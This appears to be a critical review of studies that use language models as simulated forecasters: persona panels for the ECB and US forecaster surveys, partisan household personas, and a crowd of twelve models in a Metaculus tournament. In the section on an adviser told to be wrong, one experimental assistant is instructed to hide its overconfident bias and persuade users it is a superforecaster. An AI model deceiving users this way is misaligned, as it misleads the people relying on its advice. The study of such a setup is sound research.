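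Hansen and colleagues also report that the best simulated forecasters generally beat the best human ones in 2024. But in 63 of 66 cases, the errors listed for the best humans are identical to those for the human median. They therefore seem to have compared the best of many simulated forecasts, chosen after the outcomes were known, with an ordinary human forecast.

A cleaner test needs outcomes that cannot be in the model's training data. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, used GPT-3.5, whose stated training cutoff, September 2021, came before the surge in British inflation. Its answers tracked household expectations and official figures at short horizons, although tests by Pęzik and colleagues suggest that at least one version of GPT-3.5 had information about later events. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) collects forecasts before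 the official figures come out, which removes the doubt about cutoffs. But a quarterly survey tested this way yields only four new results per variable each year, so a difference of a few percent between two panels could take decades to confirm.

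## 2,368 synthetic economists and the ECB's survey

The European Central Bank (ECB) has surveyed professional forecasters about euro-area inflation, growth and unemployment every quarter since 1999. Iadisernia and Camassa, of the Bank of Italy, had GPT-4o answer 50 rounds of this survey under 2,368 personas. They also ran the same prompt without a persona 100 times per round, so their study isolates the effect of personas better than the US study does. The personas did not measurably improve the panel's accuracy, and in a typical round most of the simulated economists gave exactly the same number.

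### From 370 million descriptions to 2,368

The personas came from PersonaHub, a collection that Tencent AI Lab drew from web data. According to *Polypersona* (2025), PersonaHub is meant to help language models generate varied synthetic text. Iadisernia and Camassa started with about 370 million descriptions of experts in many fields and narrowed them down in steps.

| Step | Personas left |
|---|---|
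| Public PersonaHub descriptions | about 370 million |
| Keep monetary policy topics, remove named people | about 200,000 |
| Remove near-duplicates | about 43,000 |
| Keep neutral euro-area experts | 2,368 |

A description passed the topic filter if it contained at least two terms from a list that included "central banking" and "Governing Council". In the last step, GPT-4o mini judged whether each description had a link to the euro area, showed real knowledge of monetary policy, and was neutral in tone. It did this three times per description, and the majority verdict counted. Two people also rated a random sample of 50 descriptions. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.61 to 0.81 across the three criteria.

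The neutrality rule excluded loaded words such as "reckless" and phrases such as "skeptical of" or "optimistic about". One persona that passed was a financial economist who studies how closely the euro area's business cycle follows the American one. A bank economist who was optimistic about US growth failed, though that description also focused too little on the euro area.

This filter probably removed the personas most likely to change a forecast. A persona who is optimistic about growth has a reason to give a higher number, while one who is interested in business cycles has no reason to go higher or lower. The study's null result therefore applies only to neutral expert personas. Iadisernia and Camassa cite an experiment in which personas with political leanings produced partisan differences in inflation forecasts.

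### What each prompt contained

The paper prints a prompt for the first round of 2013. The prompt gives the date as January 16, 2013, then the persona, then the latest figures, such as inflation of 2.2% and unemployment of 12%. It also includes the human panel's median forecasts from the previous round and the full text of the ECB's latest policy statement. In that statement, the bank's president said inflation was expected to fall below 2% that year.

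The model had to forecast inflation, core inflation, real GDP growth and unemployment. For each variable, it had to give one number for the current year, the next year, the year after that and a long-term horizon, which in this prompt was 2017. The reply could contain only the numbers. The temperature was 1, as in the US study.

GPT-4o's stated training cutoff was October 2023. Iadisernia and Camassa treat the 44 survey rounds up to the end of 2023 as overlapping with the training data and the six rounds from early 2024 to the spring of 2025 as a real test. The version they used dates from November 2024, so later stages of training could have included some news from 2024.

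### Accuracy against the human panel

The table compares the errors of the two panels' median forecasts in percentage points, with the simulated panel first. On average, 56 to 58 people answered each round of the human survey.

| Variable | Current year, to 2023 | Next year, to 2023 | Current year, 2024–25 | Next year, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.10 / 0.01 | 0.13 / 0.19 |
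| Core inflation | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.25 / 0.30 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Real GDP growth | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.17 / 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.20 |
| Unemployment | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.47 / 0.42 | 0.05 / 0.15 | 0.05 / 0.02 |

Overall, the two panels were about equally accurate. With the two longer horizons included, their errors up to 2023 were the same in eight of sixteen comparisons. The largest gap was in forecasts of GDP growth two years ahead, where the simulated panel's error was 0.60 and the human panel's was 0.90. That advantage comes entirely from years covered by the training data, and the later rounds cannot confirm it because their outcomes are not yet known.

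As in the US study, some of the similarity may come from the model copying the past medians in its prompt. Iadisernia and Camassa propose removing them in future work.

They describe these figures as mean absolute errors, but many of them look like medians. Of the 32 errors for rounds up to 2023, 26 are multiples of 0.05. An average over dozens of rounds would be a multiple of 0.05 only about one time in five, but a median of errors recorded to one decimal place always would be. If the figures are medians, they reveal little about the largest errors, and this period includes both the pandemic and the 2022 inflation surge.

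The results for 2024 and 2025 are also less certain than they look, because Iadisernia and Camassa probably used incomplete figures for 2025. Their rule is to compare each forecast with the first annual figure published after the year has ended. When the paper appeared in November 2025, such figures existed only for the current-year forecasts from the four rounds of 2024. Yet the table includes errors for next-year forecasts, and the paper mentions four to six observations per comparison.

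### How six rounds became significant at the 1% level

Iadisernia and Camassa also report how often each panel came closer to the outcome. They mark every comparison as significant at the 1% level, including those from 2024 and 2025. But an exact one-tailed test on six rounds cannot reach that level. If the two panels are equally good and never tie, the chance that the simulated panel wins all six rounds is (1/2)⁶ = 1/64, or 1.6%, which is the lowest possible p-value. With four rounds, the minimum is 1/16, or 6.3%.

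For current-year inflation after 2023, the simulated panel is reported to have won 28% of the time and the human panel 68%. These can't be shares of the six rounds, which could only be 0, 17, 33, 50, 67, 83 or 100%. An appendix also gives percentages for single rounds, in which a panel's median can only win, lose or tie, so the percentages probably don't come from comparing the two medians once per round.

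The test therefore probably treated every persona in every round as a separate contest. That turns six rounds into 14,208 observations, enough to make almost any departure from 50% look significant. Because the personas gave nearly identical answers, these observations are close to six results, each counted 2,368 times.

Some of the marks also contradict the test that supposedly produced them. According to the paper, a mark means the simulated panel won significantly more than half the time. For current-year unemployment up to 2023, it won 13% of the time and the human panel won 32%, yet this comparison has the same 1% mark. The marks are not evidence that either panel forecasts better.

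### The ablation

To measure the effect of the personas, Iadisernia and Camassa compared the median of the 2,368 personas' answers with the median of the 100 answers without a persona for each combination of round, variable and horizon. The average difference in error was 0.01 percentage points (p = 0.31). A second test compared the full distributions of errors and also found no significant difference (p = 0.28).

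It is unclear whether the forecasts were slightly better with or without personas. The paper defines the difference as the error with personas minus the error without, so a difference of 0.01 implies that personas made the forecasts slightly worse. But the reported test statistic is −1.02, and its negative sign implies that personas made them slightly better.

Either way, these figures imply a standard error of about 0.01, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.02 points. At best, the personas reduced the error by about 0.03 points, less than 5% of the simulated panel's average error of 0.65 across all variables and horizons up to 2023. The interval is somewhat too narrow, because one surprise, such as a recession, affects many forecasts at once.

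A comparison of medians can also miss changes in individual answers. If every run without a persona predicts inflation of 2.1%, and a third of the personas raise this to 2.3%, the median is still 2.1%. Personas that raise forecasts can also offset others that lower them. The ablation therefore shows that the personas did not improve the panel's median forecast, but it gives little evidence about whether any single persona forecasts better than a prompt without one.

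Rich and Tracy (2021), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, found that some human participants in the ECB survey were systematically more accurate than others, and that these differences changed with how difficult the period was to forecast. In his discussion of the US study, Paredes asked who the best simulated forecasters are and whether their education, type of employer or experience explains their accuracy.

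Iadisernia and Camassa could check this with their existing forecasts by picking the most accurate personas from the earlier rounds and testing whether they were still more accurate than the rest in the later ones. Picking from all the rounds would mostly select lucky personas, because some of the 2,368 are bound to do well by chance.

### Why the simulated economists agreed

The simulated panel's forecasts were far closer together than the human panel's. The table gives the standard deviation of the forecasts within a typical round, in percentage points.

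| Forecast | Simulated panel | Human panel |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current year | 0.030 | 0.164 |
| Inflation, long term | 0.009 | 0.210 |
| GDP growth, current year | 0.040 | 0.183 |
| GDP growth, long term | 0.018 | 0.300 |
| Unemployment, current year | 0.047 | 0.194 |
| Unemployment, long term | 0.024 | 0.582 |

Iadisernia and Camassa also report the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the forecasts. It was between 0.18 and 0.70 points for the human panel but zero in 13 of 16 cases for the simulated panel, so at least half the personas gave the same number in those cases. The personas' standard deviation of 0.030 for current-year inflation is what would result if nine in ten gave the same forecast and the rest gave one 0.1 points higher.

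Human forecasters disagreed more about the long term than about the current year, while the simulated ones disagreed less about the long term. A likely reason is that the model relied on the long-term median in the prompt. The 2013 prompt gave the human panel's median of 2.0% for inflation in 2017, and the policy statement repeated the ECB's aim of keeping inflation below, but close to, 2%. With little else in the prompt about 2017, almost every persona could settle on the same number. Comparing the long-term answers with the medians supplied would show how often the personas repeated them.

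Because the simulated forecasters agree so closely, the size of the panel is almost irrelevant. If we treat the error of the median forecast as the part that all forecasters share, their errors for current-year inflation have a correlation of about 0.98. By the formula for the effective number of forecasters, all 2,368 are equivalent to about 1.02 independent ones. The same rough calculation for the human panel gives a correlation of about 0.57, which makes it equivalent to about 1.7 independent forecasters.

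The survey also shows policymakers how much forecasters disagree, which Paredes notes is informative, for example as a sign of uncertainty. A simulated panel can't replace this use if nearly all its economists answer 2.1% in both calm and turbulent years, because the spread of their answers then carries almost no such information.

Iadisernia and Camassa conclude that the model has "limited sensitivity to prompt variations" in this task. They do not report the spread of the 100 runs without a persona, which would be the most direct evidence. Those runs also varied because of the temperature setting. If their standard deviation was also about 0.03, the personas added nothing to the spread. If it was much smaller, the personas did affect individual forecasts, even though the median stayed the same.

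The US study found no such collapse. One quarter ahead, the simulated inflation forecasts were more spread out than the human ones, although those figures seem to combine 25 years of surveys. Annualized quarterly inflation also varies much more than a yearly average, which leaves more room for disagreement.

The form of the answer may matter too. According to Hansen and colleagues' February 2025 draft, their simulated forecasters also gave a one- or two-sentence explanation, whereas the ECB prompt allowed only numbers. If the model wrote its explanation first, different personas could have led to different arguments and so to different numbers. Asking for a short explanation in the ECB prompt would be an easy test.

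### Why the two ablations differ

In the US study, removing the personas raised the error of real GDP forecasts by 15% for the current quarter and by 4% for four quarters ahead. The studies differ in so many ways that both results could be correct.

| | US survey | ECB survey |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | Real panelists, with names and employers | Anonymous experts, described by their interests |
| Model | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
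| Period | 1999–2023 | 2013–2025 |
| Context in the prompt | Latest data and past medians | The same, plus the ECB's policy statement |
| Runs without a persona | Number not reported | 100 per round |
| Measure | Mean error for each variable | Average difference across all variables |

The choice of measure may explain much of the conflict. For unemployment and inflation, removing the personas raised the US errors by 2% at most. The ECB study cannot rule out effects that small, so the main disagreement is about GDP.

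The US study measures GDP in dollars, while the ECB study measures GDP growth. A 15% increase in the US panel's $91 billion error is about $14 billion, or 0.1% of average GDP over the period. An effect of that size could easily leave the median unchanged when growth forecasts are given to one decimal place. Hansen and colleagues could test this by converting their forecasts to growth rates and repeating the comparison.

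Chance may also have contributed. Only 5 of the 44 differences in the US ablation were significant at the 5% level, and about two would be significant by chance even if personas had no effect. If the version without personas used fewer runs, that would have favored the personas too.

Real biographies might still improve accuracy in a way that generic ones cannot. Many bank economists publish forecasts and give interviews, so a real name could lead the model to recall what that person or their employer had predicted. This could not have happened in the ECB study, because its filter removed every description that named an individual. Shuffling the names among the US personas could test this explanation. If accuracy stayed the same, the names would not be the source of the gain.

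It is not obvious why a realistic biography should make a forecast more accurate. Hansen and colleagues argue in their conference slides that characteristics such as education and employer help a model capture a forecaster's systematic bias, which brings its forecasts closer to human ones. But if a bank's economists usually forecast inflation 0.2 points too high, a persona that reproduces this bias imitates them better while forecasting less accurately.

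Paredes similarly distinguishes the goal of reproducing the survey's expectations from that of forecasting more accurately. Both ablations measured only accuracy, so a persona could have made the answers more human without improving the score. The US survey is anonymous, but its data show whether each forecaster works for a financial firm, so researchers could check whether simulated economists at financial firms differ from the others in the same way real ones do.

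The remaining differences are also untested. Iadisernia and Camassa say that early trials with GPT-4o mini, the model from the US study, gave similar results, but they give no figures and do not say whether those trials included the ablation. Hansen and colleagues could test the effect of the period by limiting their comparison to surveys from 2013 onwards. The ECB's policy statement may have left the personas with less to add, because it gave every simulated economist the same expert account of the economy. Iadisernia and Camassa could test this by removing the statement from both versions of the prompt and checking whether the personas then made a difference.

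## Personas with built-in biases: partisan households and an overconfident adviser

The euro-area study kept only neutral experts, which may be why its personas barely changed the forecasts. Other researchers have given models personas with a view or a flaw, such as a Republican voter or a forecaster who ignores past frequencies.

Suppose a model forecasts 3% inflation without a persona and 4% when told to answer as a Republican voter. Comparing the two numbers shows only that the persona changed the forecast. A researcher would also need Republicans' own forecasts to tell whether the change resembles a real bias, and the actual inflation rate to tell whether it made the forecast better or worse.

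### Simulated American households

In *Generating Inflation Expectations with Large Language Models*, Zarifhonarvar (2025) simulated the Survey of Consumer Expectations, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks households about future inflation. The main experiment, in April 2025, used 7,580 personas with the age, gender, marital status, education, income and home state of real respondents. Seven models played these roles: three from OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1), two from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), and the open models DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3 70B.

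Each simulated household first divided 100% among ten ranges of inflation or deflation over the next year. Nine of the ten groups then read a piece of information, such as the current mortgage rate or the Federal Reserve's inflation projections. Finally, every household gave its forecast as a single number.

Zarifhonarvar tested political party, which the main experiment did not include, in a separate pilot with only 200 answers, 40 for each of five prompts: no persona, a Republican, a Democrat, a Texan and a Californian. The Republican persona gave higher forecasts than the others when asked for a single number, but the personas' answers were much more alike when they were asked for probabilities. The paper does not name the model and shows the partisan gap only in a graph, without giving its size.

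The comparison with real people is also indirect, because it uses Texas and California as stand-ins for the two parties. In the household survey from January to September 2023, Texans' average forecast for inflation over the next year was 9.5%, and Californians' was 5.4%. The medians were much closer, at 5.5% and 4.5%.

Party cannot explain the whole gap between the averages. Suppose 55% of the Texans and 35% of the Californians are Republicans, and party is the only reason the states differ. The gap between the states would then be a fifth of the gap between the parties, so Republicans would have to expect inflation about 21 points higher than Democrats do. Extreme answers or local prices more likely explain much of the difference. The pilot is therefore evidence that a party label changes the number, but only weak evidence that the change matches a real partisan bias.

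Stronger evidence that personas change the model's forecasts comes from another pilot, run in September 2024, probably with GPT-4o mini. Zarifhonarvar compared about 6,500 answers from household personas with as many from the same model without a persona. The average inflation forecast for the next year was 4.6% with personas and 3.7% without. Personas even raised the model's estimate of inflation over the past year, which is a matter of fact, from 3.9% to 5.0%.

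The 0.9-point effect is far larger than any in the euro-area study. The household prompts described ordinary people rather than economists, and their first questions included no recent data or past consensus that the model could copy.

### The same household in four models

Surveys have repeatedly found that people with lower incomes or less education expect higher inflation. The table shows whether the personas in the main experiment did the same. It gives their average inflation forecast, in percent, for the next year, before they received any information.

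| Model | Income under $50,000 | Income over $100,000 | High school | College |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.90 | 3.23 | 4.01 | 3.18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.11 | 1.91 | 2.17 | 1.92 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.66 | 2.68 | 2.72 | 2.59 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.58 | 2.76 | 2.63 | 2.69 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet clearly reproduced the human pattern, and GPT-4.1 reproduced it weakly. DeepSeek V3 showed almost no difference by income, and Llama 3 slightly reversed both patterns.

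GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 nearly swapped results when they later gave a single number. After adjusting for each persona's first answer and the information it received, GPT-4.1's high-income personas gave slightly higher forecasts than its low-income ones, while Llama 3's gave lower forecasts. A match with human surveys in one model and one question format therefore doesn't guarantee a match in another.

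The question format can matter more than the persona. In a further test, GPT-4o gave its forecast first as a single number and then as probabilities. In the group that received no information in between, the average forecast fell from 3.5% to 2.2%, a larger difference than any income or education gap in the table.

New information also reduces the differences between personas. Zarifhonarvar estimated that when two GPT-4.1 households differed by one point in their first answers, their second answers differed by an average of 0.56 points if they received no information, but only 0.12 points if they had read current inflation and the Federal Reserve's projections. This may help explain why the economists in the euro-area study agreed so closely, since their prompts contained similar information.

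### Forecasts above actual inflation

In an early pilot in April 2024, GPT-4 Turbo's inflation forecasts for the next year averaged 5.0%, when actual inflation was 3.48%. Zarifhonarvar compares this to households' tendency to expect more inflation than occurs.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because 3.48% was inflation at the time of the experiment and the model was forecasting inflation for the following year. The description of this pilot also mentions no household personas, so the high forecasts probably come from the model or the question rather than from a persona.

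The calculation method may also have raised the average. Zarifhonarvar multiplied each probability by the midpoint of its range and added the results. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance to inflation of 2 to 4%, 30% to 4 to 8%, 15% to 8 to 12%, and 5% to anything higher. If the top range counts as 14%, the forecast is 5.5%, even though the model gives 2 to 4% the highest probability. Without any documents provided, GPT-4 Turbo estimated past inflation at 2.4% when it gave a single number, but its forecast for next year was 5.3% by this method.

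The model's resemblance to households also depends on whether one compares means or medians. In the April 2024 household survey, the mean forecast was 5.4% and the median was 3.3%, because a few very high answers raised the mean. The model's mean and median were both about 5%.

Later models mostly did not have this upward bias. In April 2025, the median household expected inflation of 3.6%. Before receiving any information, six of the seven models gave lower average forecasts, and GPT-4.1's average was 2.0%.

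None of this shows whether the personas made forecasts more accurate, and Zarifhonarvar says the study is about how models form expectations rather than how accurate they are. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) tested accuracy in *ChatMacro* by collecting ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation in real time, and found them "largely inaccurate and stale". ChatGPT's forecasts for past periods, made under instructions to ignore later information, had looked as good as standard benchmarks.

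### Imitation or stereotype?

A model can learn that Republicans worry about inflation from articles about Republicans as easily as from what Republicans write themselves. Its persona may then be a stereotype, biased in the right direction but by the wrong amount or in the wrong circumstances. Such a persona can exaggerate differences between groups or understate differences within them.

There is good evidence that the models' forecasts vary too little. After the information step, their standard deviation was between 0.3 and 0.6 points for six of the seven models, compared with 13 to 15 points among real Texans and Californians in 2023, though extreme answers account for part of the human spread. Zarifhonarvar acknowledges that the models' answers are often too uniform and lack the extremes found in human surveys.

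Raising the temperature did not fix this. At a setting of 1.5, GPT-4o's forecasts averaged 122%, with a standard deviation of about 4,800 points.

Flattening can make two groups look more different even if the gap between their averages is realistic. If the human answers followed bell curves, a randomly chosen Texan would have given a higher forecast than a randomly chosen Californian about 58% of the time. If Republican and Democratic personas differ by one point on average, and forecasts within each group have a standard deviation of 0.8, as in the September 2024 pilot, a randomly chosen Republican persona would give a higher forecast than a randomly chosen Democratic one about 81% of the time. Party would then appear to predict a person's answer much better than it does.

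A party label also leaves out personal economic experience. Koh and Monninger (2026) estimate that differences in this experience are still the main source of disagreement about the economy among households, even though partisan divisions have grown since 2016. A persona defined only by party gives the model no job, rent or grocery bill to generalize from. The demographic personas include an income, but no history of raises or layoffs.

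Whether the partisan gap reverses with political control is a better test of the personas than the size of the gap. Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn’t Cheap*, surveyed people before and after the 2024 US presidential election and found that the partisan gap in their inflation expectations did reverse. All the pilots that Zarifhonarvar dates took place in 2024, under a Democratic president, so they cannot show whether the personas' gap would reverse too. Changing only the president's party in the prompt would easily test this. If the Republican persona still gave the higher forecast under a Republican president, the model would be repeating a fixed association between Republicans and inflation.

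A persona that perfectly matches survey answers might still not capture what partisans believe. Rholes and Wabitsch offered some participants money for accurate answers, which narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by about 70%. Ordinary survey answers, and personas that match them, may therefore reflect what people say when nothing depends on it. But the evidence is mixed. PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* describes a study by the political scientist Matthew Graham, which suggests that partisan differences in how Americans saw the economy after that election may have been sincere.

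Researchers also disagree about whether simulated households react to news as real ones do. The models in Zarifhonarvar's experiment responded more to inflation projections than to mortgage rates, while mortgage rates had larger effects on people in an earlier survey. But that survey dates from 2019 and used a different group of households. Wu, Xi and Xie (2025) report that their simulated households responded much like real ones in a ten-wave randomized survey experiment run between 2018 and 2023, but published results from those surveys may have been in the model's training data. Even if simulated households react to news realistically, their views before the news could still be stereotyped.

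### An adviser told to be wrong

A persona's bias can also affect the people who consult it. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024; published in a journal in 2025), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues tested this by giving human forecasters one of two assistants built on GPT-4 Turbo. The model had no internet access, and its training data ended in April 2023.

The "superforecasting" assistant's prompt resembled the long superforecaster persona in the test of 38 prompts. The other assistant had instructions to ignore past frequencies, take an extreme position and admit no uncertainty. It also had instructions to hide its bias and convince people that it was a superforecaster.

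The researchers recruited 1,152 people online in November 2023 and kept the 991 who passed an attention check and used their assistant. Each participant forecast six quantities for the end of December. A control group used DaVinci-003, an older and weaker model that was instructed not to make any forecasts.

The researchers first asked each assistant for its own forecasts. The superforecasting assistant was closer to the truth on all six questions, with an average error of 25%, compared with 163% for the overconfident one. Bad enough persona instructions can therefore make a model much less accurate. The result is only weakly comparable to that of a partisan persona, though, because the overconfident assistant's prompt explicitly required forecasts "very different from any historical trend". The result also appears to rest on one answer per question.

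The table gives the average errors of the people in each group, then the errors in the assistants' own forecasts. To make the questions comparable, the researchers limited extreme values and divided people's errors by the control group's standard deviation.

| Question | People, control | People, superforecasting | People, overconfident | Assistant, superforecasting | Assistant, overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
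| US transport share index | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 | −6% | +13% |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 | +20% | +471% |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 | −49% | +57% |
| Commercial flights | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −4% | +46% |
| New AI papers | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 | −55% | +322% |
| Rubles per dollar | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 | −15% | +70% |
| Average | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 | | |

The superforecasting assistant reduced people's average error by 24% and the overconfident one by 28%. The difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.39).

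A question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind the currency, had a large effect on this comparison. Many people gave answers that were far too low, possibly because they confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin. The median forecast in the overconfident group was about 100,000 times as high as in the others, and closer to the truth. Without this question, the superforecasting assistant reduced the error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, and the difference became significant (p = 0.024). The researchers decided to drop the question only after seeing the data, so this result needs replication.

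People with the overconfident assistant did better on the hash rate, the share index and the number of flights, and the other group did better on the remaining three of the six questions.

The bad adviser probably helped because its forecasts were still roughly the right size. Someone who has never heard of the share index could be wrong by a factor of ten, so a forecast 13% too high is a great improvement. The researchers' graphs support this explanation, because the overconfident group's advantage came mostly from having fewer answers that reached the limit for extreme errors.

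The control group's model was weaker and also gave no forecasts, so the gains do not show what either persona added. Measuring that would require a third group using GPT-4 Turbo with a neutral prompt. The experiment also had no group without an assistant, and it did not test whether either persona resembles a real group of people.

### Less skilled forecasters and the crowd

Schoenegger and colleagues expected the assistants to help less skilled forecasters most, as AI tools had in several other kinds of work. They ranked participants on three short probability questions and on how well they guessed other people's answers, then compared the top and bottom halves. The benefit was almost identical in both halves (p = 0.95 for the superforecasting assistant and 0.99 for the overconfident one).

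The test could have missed a sizable difference. The superforecasting assistant reduced the error of the less skilled half by 0.21, and the standard error implies that the reduction for the more skilled half could have been anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.3. Three probability questions are also too few to measure skill well.

The researchers also worried that people who consulted the same assistant would give similar forecasts, making their median less accurate. Their measure of the crowd's error was 0.55 for the control group, 0.52 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.41 with the overconfident one. Without the hash-rate question, the figures were 0.15, 0.11 and 0.28. On the remaining questions, the overconfident assistant made individuals more accurate than the control group but nearly doubled the crowd's error. This could happen if many people adopted the bias of the assistant, whose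 own forecasts were too high on every question.

Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that the evidence on crowds is mixed, but they do not make clear whether they measured the error of the median forecast or the median of people's individual errors. If one person is 10 points too high and another 10 points too low, their median forecast is exactly right, but their median error is 10 points. Only the error of the median forecast measures the crowd's accuracy. Neither measure directly shows whether the assistants made people's forecasts more alike, and the paper does not report the spread of forecasts in each group.

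## Twelve models against a crowd of 925 people

In the last few sections, one model played many roles to simulate a panel. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* instead gave different models the same role. Philipp Schoenegger, Indre Tuminauskaite, Peter Park, Rafael Bastos and Philip Tetlock pooled the forecasts of twelve models and compared them with those of a human crowd in a live Metaculus tournament. The two crowds had almost the same score on 31 questions, but that was too few questions to show that the crowds were equally accurate.

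All twelve models date from 2023, so their scores are out of date. Researchers still cite the study, for example in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), and later work has tested larger crowds.

### How the two crowds forecast

The tournament ran from October 2023 to January 2024. Its 31 yes-or-no questions included whether Bitcoin would reach $40,000 before the new year and whether at least four of nine large European cities would have a white Christmas. The researchers asked each model each question three times within 48 hours of the question opening. Nobody knew the outcomes yet, so the models' training data could not have contained them.

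The researchers collected 1,007 of the 1,116 forecasts they had planned. Some models had technical problems, others declined certain questions (Qwen-7B-Chat often refused those about conflicts), and Google replaced the model behind Bard partway through. The crowd's forecast for each question was the median of the available forecasts.

Some of the twelve models were closely related. The set included GPT-4 with and without Bing search, and PaLM 2 on its own and inside Bard. Solar-0-70B is a variant of Llama 2.

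Every model received the same prompt, which told it to act as a superforecaster, weigh reasons on both sides and consider how often similar events happen. The researchers chose this prompt for its consistently formatted answers, not for its accuracy. Any gain from pooling must therefore come from differences between models and from random variation rather than from varied personas. The study did not test the prompt without the superforecaster instruction, but that instruction made no measurable difference in the later test of 38 prompts.

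During the tournament, 925 people made at least one forecast. The researchers recorded the human median at about the same time as the models' forecasts, usually a day or two after a question opened, so each median probably included forecasts from far fewer than 925 people. On 15 of the questions, forecasters could not yet see what the rest of the crowd had forecast.

### The scores

The table gives each model's average Brier score and a calibration index. Lower is better for both.

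| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| GPT-4 with Bing | 0.16 | 0.088 |
| Bard (PaLM 2) | 0.19 | 0.071 |
| Falcon-180B | 0.21 | 0.027 |
| Claude 2 | 0.21 | 0.082 |
| Solar-0-70B | 0.22 | 0.081 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.23 | 0.068 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.24 | 0.080 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 0.24 | 0.055 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct | 0.25 | 0.106 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.25 | 0.071 |
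| Coral | 0.38 | 0.212 |
| **Model crowd (median)** | **0.20** | **0.041** |
| **Human crowd (median)** | **0.19** | not reported |
| **Always 50%** | **0.25** | not reported |

The researchers registered three tests in advance. In the first, the model crowd was significantly more accurate than a constant forecast of 50% (p = 0.026, or 0.039 after correction for multiple tests). In the second, the model crowd and the human crowd did not differ significantly (p = 0.85). In the third, the individual forecasters differed in accuracy (p = 0.002), but the only pairs that differed significantly involved Coral, a model from Cohere.

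### No difference found is not the same as equal

With a p-value of 0.85, the gap between the two crowds, 0.008 before rounding, is consistent with equal accuracy or with a real difference. The standard deviations in the paper imply a 95% interval for the difference that runs from the model crowd being about 0.07 better to about 0.09 worse.

The human crowd's average score was better than the model crowd's, but its scores varied more from question to question. Running the researchers' first test on the human crowd gives a p-value of about 0.09, so by the usual standard, 31 questions are too few to show that the humans did better than always answering 50%.

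The result also depends heavily on two questions. According to the scores for each question in the 2024 preprint of *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, the humans were more accurate on 19 questions and the models on 11, with one tie. The models caught up mainly by winning two questions by a wide margin. One was whether the US Supreme Court would decide before 2024 whether to hear a case about presidential immunity, and the other was whether a major shipping company would announce a return to the Red Sea before 2024. Both events happened. The human medians were about 12% and 20%, and the models' were about 70% and 65%. Without these two questions, the human crowd leads by 0.05. A fair comparison should not depend on two questions, although removing the humans' worst questions after the fact is unfair to the models.

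Schoenegger and his co-authors therefore added an equivalence test, which they had not registered in advance. An equivalence test assumes that two scores differ by more than a chosen margin and looks for evidence against that assumption, whereas an ordinary test assumes that they are equal. It consists of two one-sided tests, one for each direction, and both must be significant. The researchers set the margin at half a standard deviation, a common convention for a medium-sized effect, which came to 0.081 in Brier score. Both tests were significant (p = 0.017 and 0.040), which is evidence that the true difference is smaller than 0.081.

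The researchers themselves describe that margin as wide, and it is too wide to support a claim of equal skill. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* (2024) points out that a forecaster who always says 50% is only 0.06 worse than the human crowd, which is within the margin. So is the gap between superforecasters and ordinary participants on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, since their combined forecasts scored 0.146 and 0.195 respectively. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and acknowledges a conflict of interest, but its arithmetic is right. However, the human crowd would not have passed a formal equivalence test against the 50% forecast on these data, because the estimate is too imprecise.

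A narrower margin would have required many more questions. The difference between the two crowds' scores on a single question had a standard deviation of about 0.22. The researchers would have needed roughly 440 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.03, which FutureSearch considers large.

Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Predict the Future*, an article from the business school where Tetlock teaches, makes a stronger claim to the public. It describes the models as "on par with human forecasters" and quotes Tetlock calling the result "a paradigm shift". Paleka and colleagues urge caution about such claims in general, because leaked information and unrepresentative questions can make models look better than they are. The tournament avoided leaks by using live questions, but this did not make the questions representative.

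Researchers and commentators still argue about when models caught up with people, though they now compare models with superforecasters rather than a general crowd. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) argues that models have now matched superforecasters, citing people who report large trading profits. Warren Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, replies that the superforecasters' predictions on ForecastBench are two years old and that today's models answer different questions. Hatch writes for Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, so he has an interest too. Metaculus also distrusts claims of parity with superforecasters that rest on backtests, and wants the same systems tested in live tournaments.

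### Did pooling help?

The model crowd scored 0.198, better than nine of its twelve members and better than their average of about 0.228. About half of the gap between the crowd and that average is due to Coral, without which the members' average is 0.214. Using the median protected the crowd from Coral's very bad forecasts, which is useful but less impressive than the twelve models' errors cancelling out.

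Beating the members' average is also a weak test, because pooling almost guarantees it. A harder test is beating the best member that someone could have picked in advance. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than both crowds, and the researchers already regarded it as one of two leading models in the group. They had some reason not to rely on it, because Schoenegger and Park had found that GPT-4 did no better than always forecasting 50% in an earlier Metaculus tournament.

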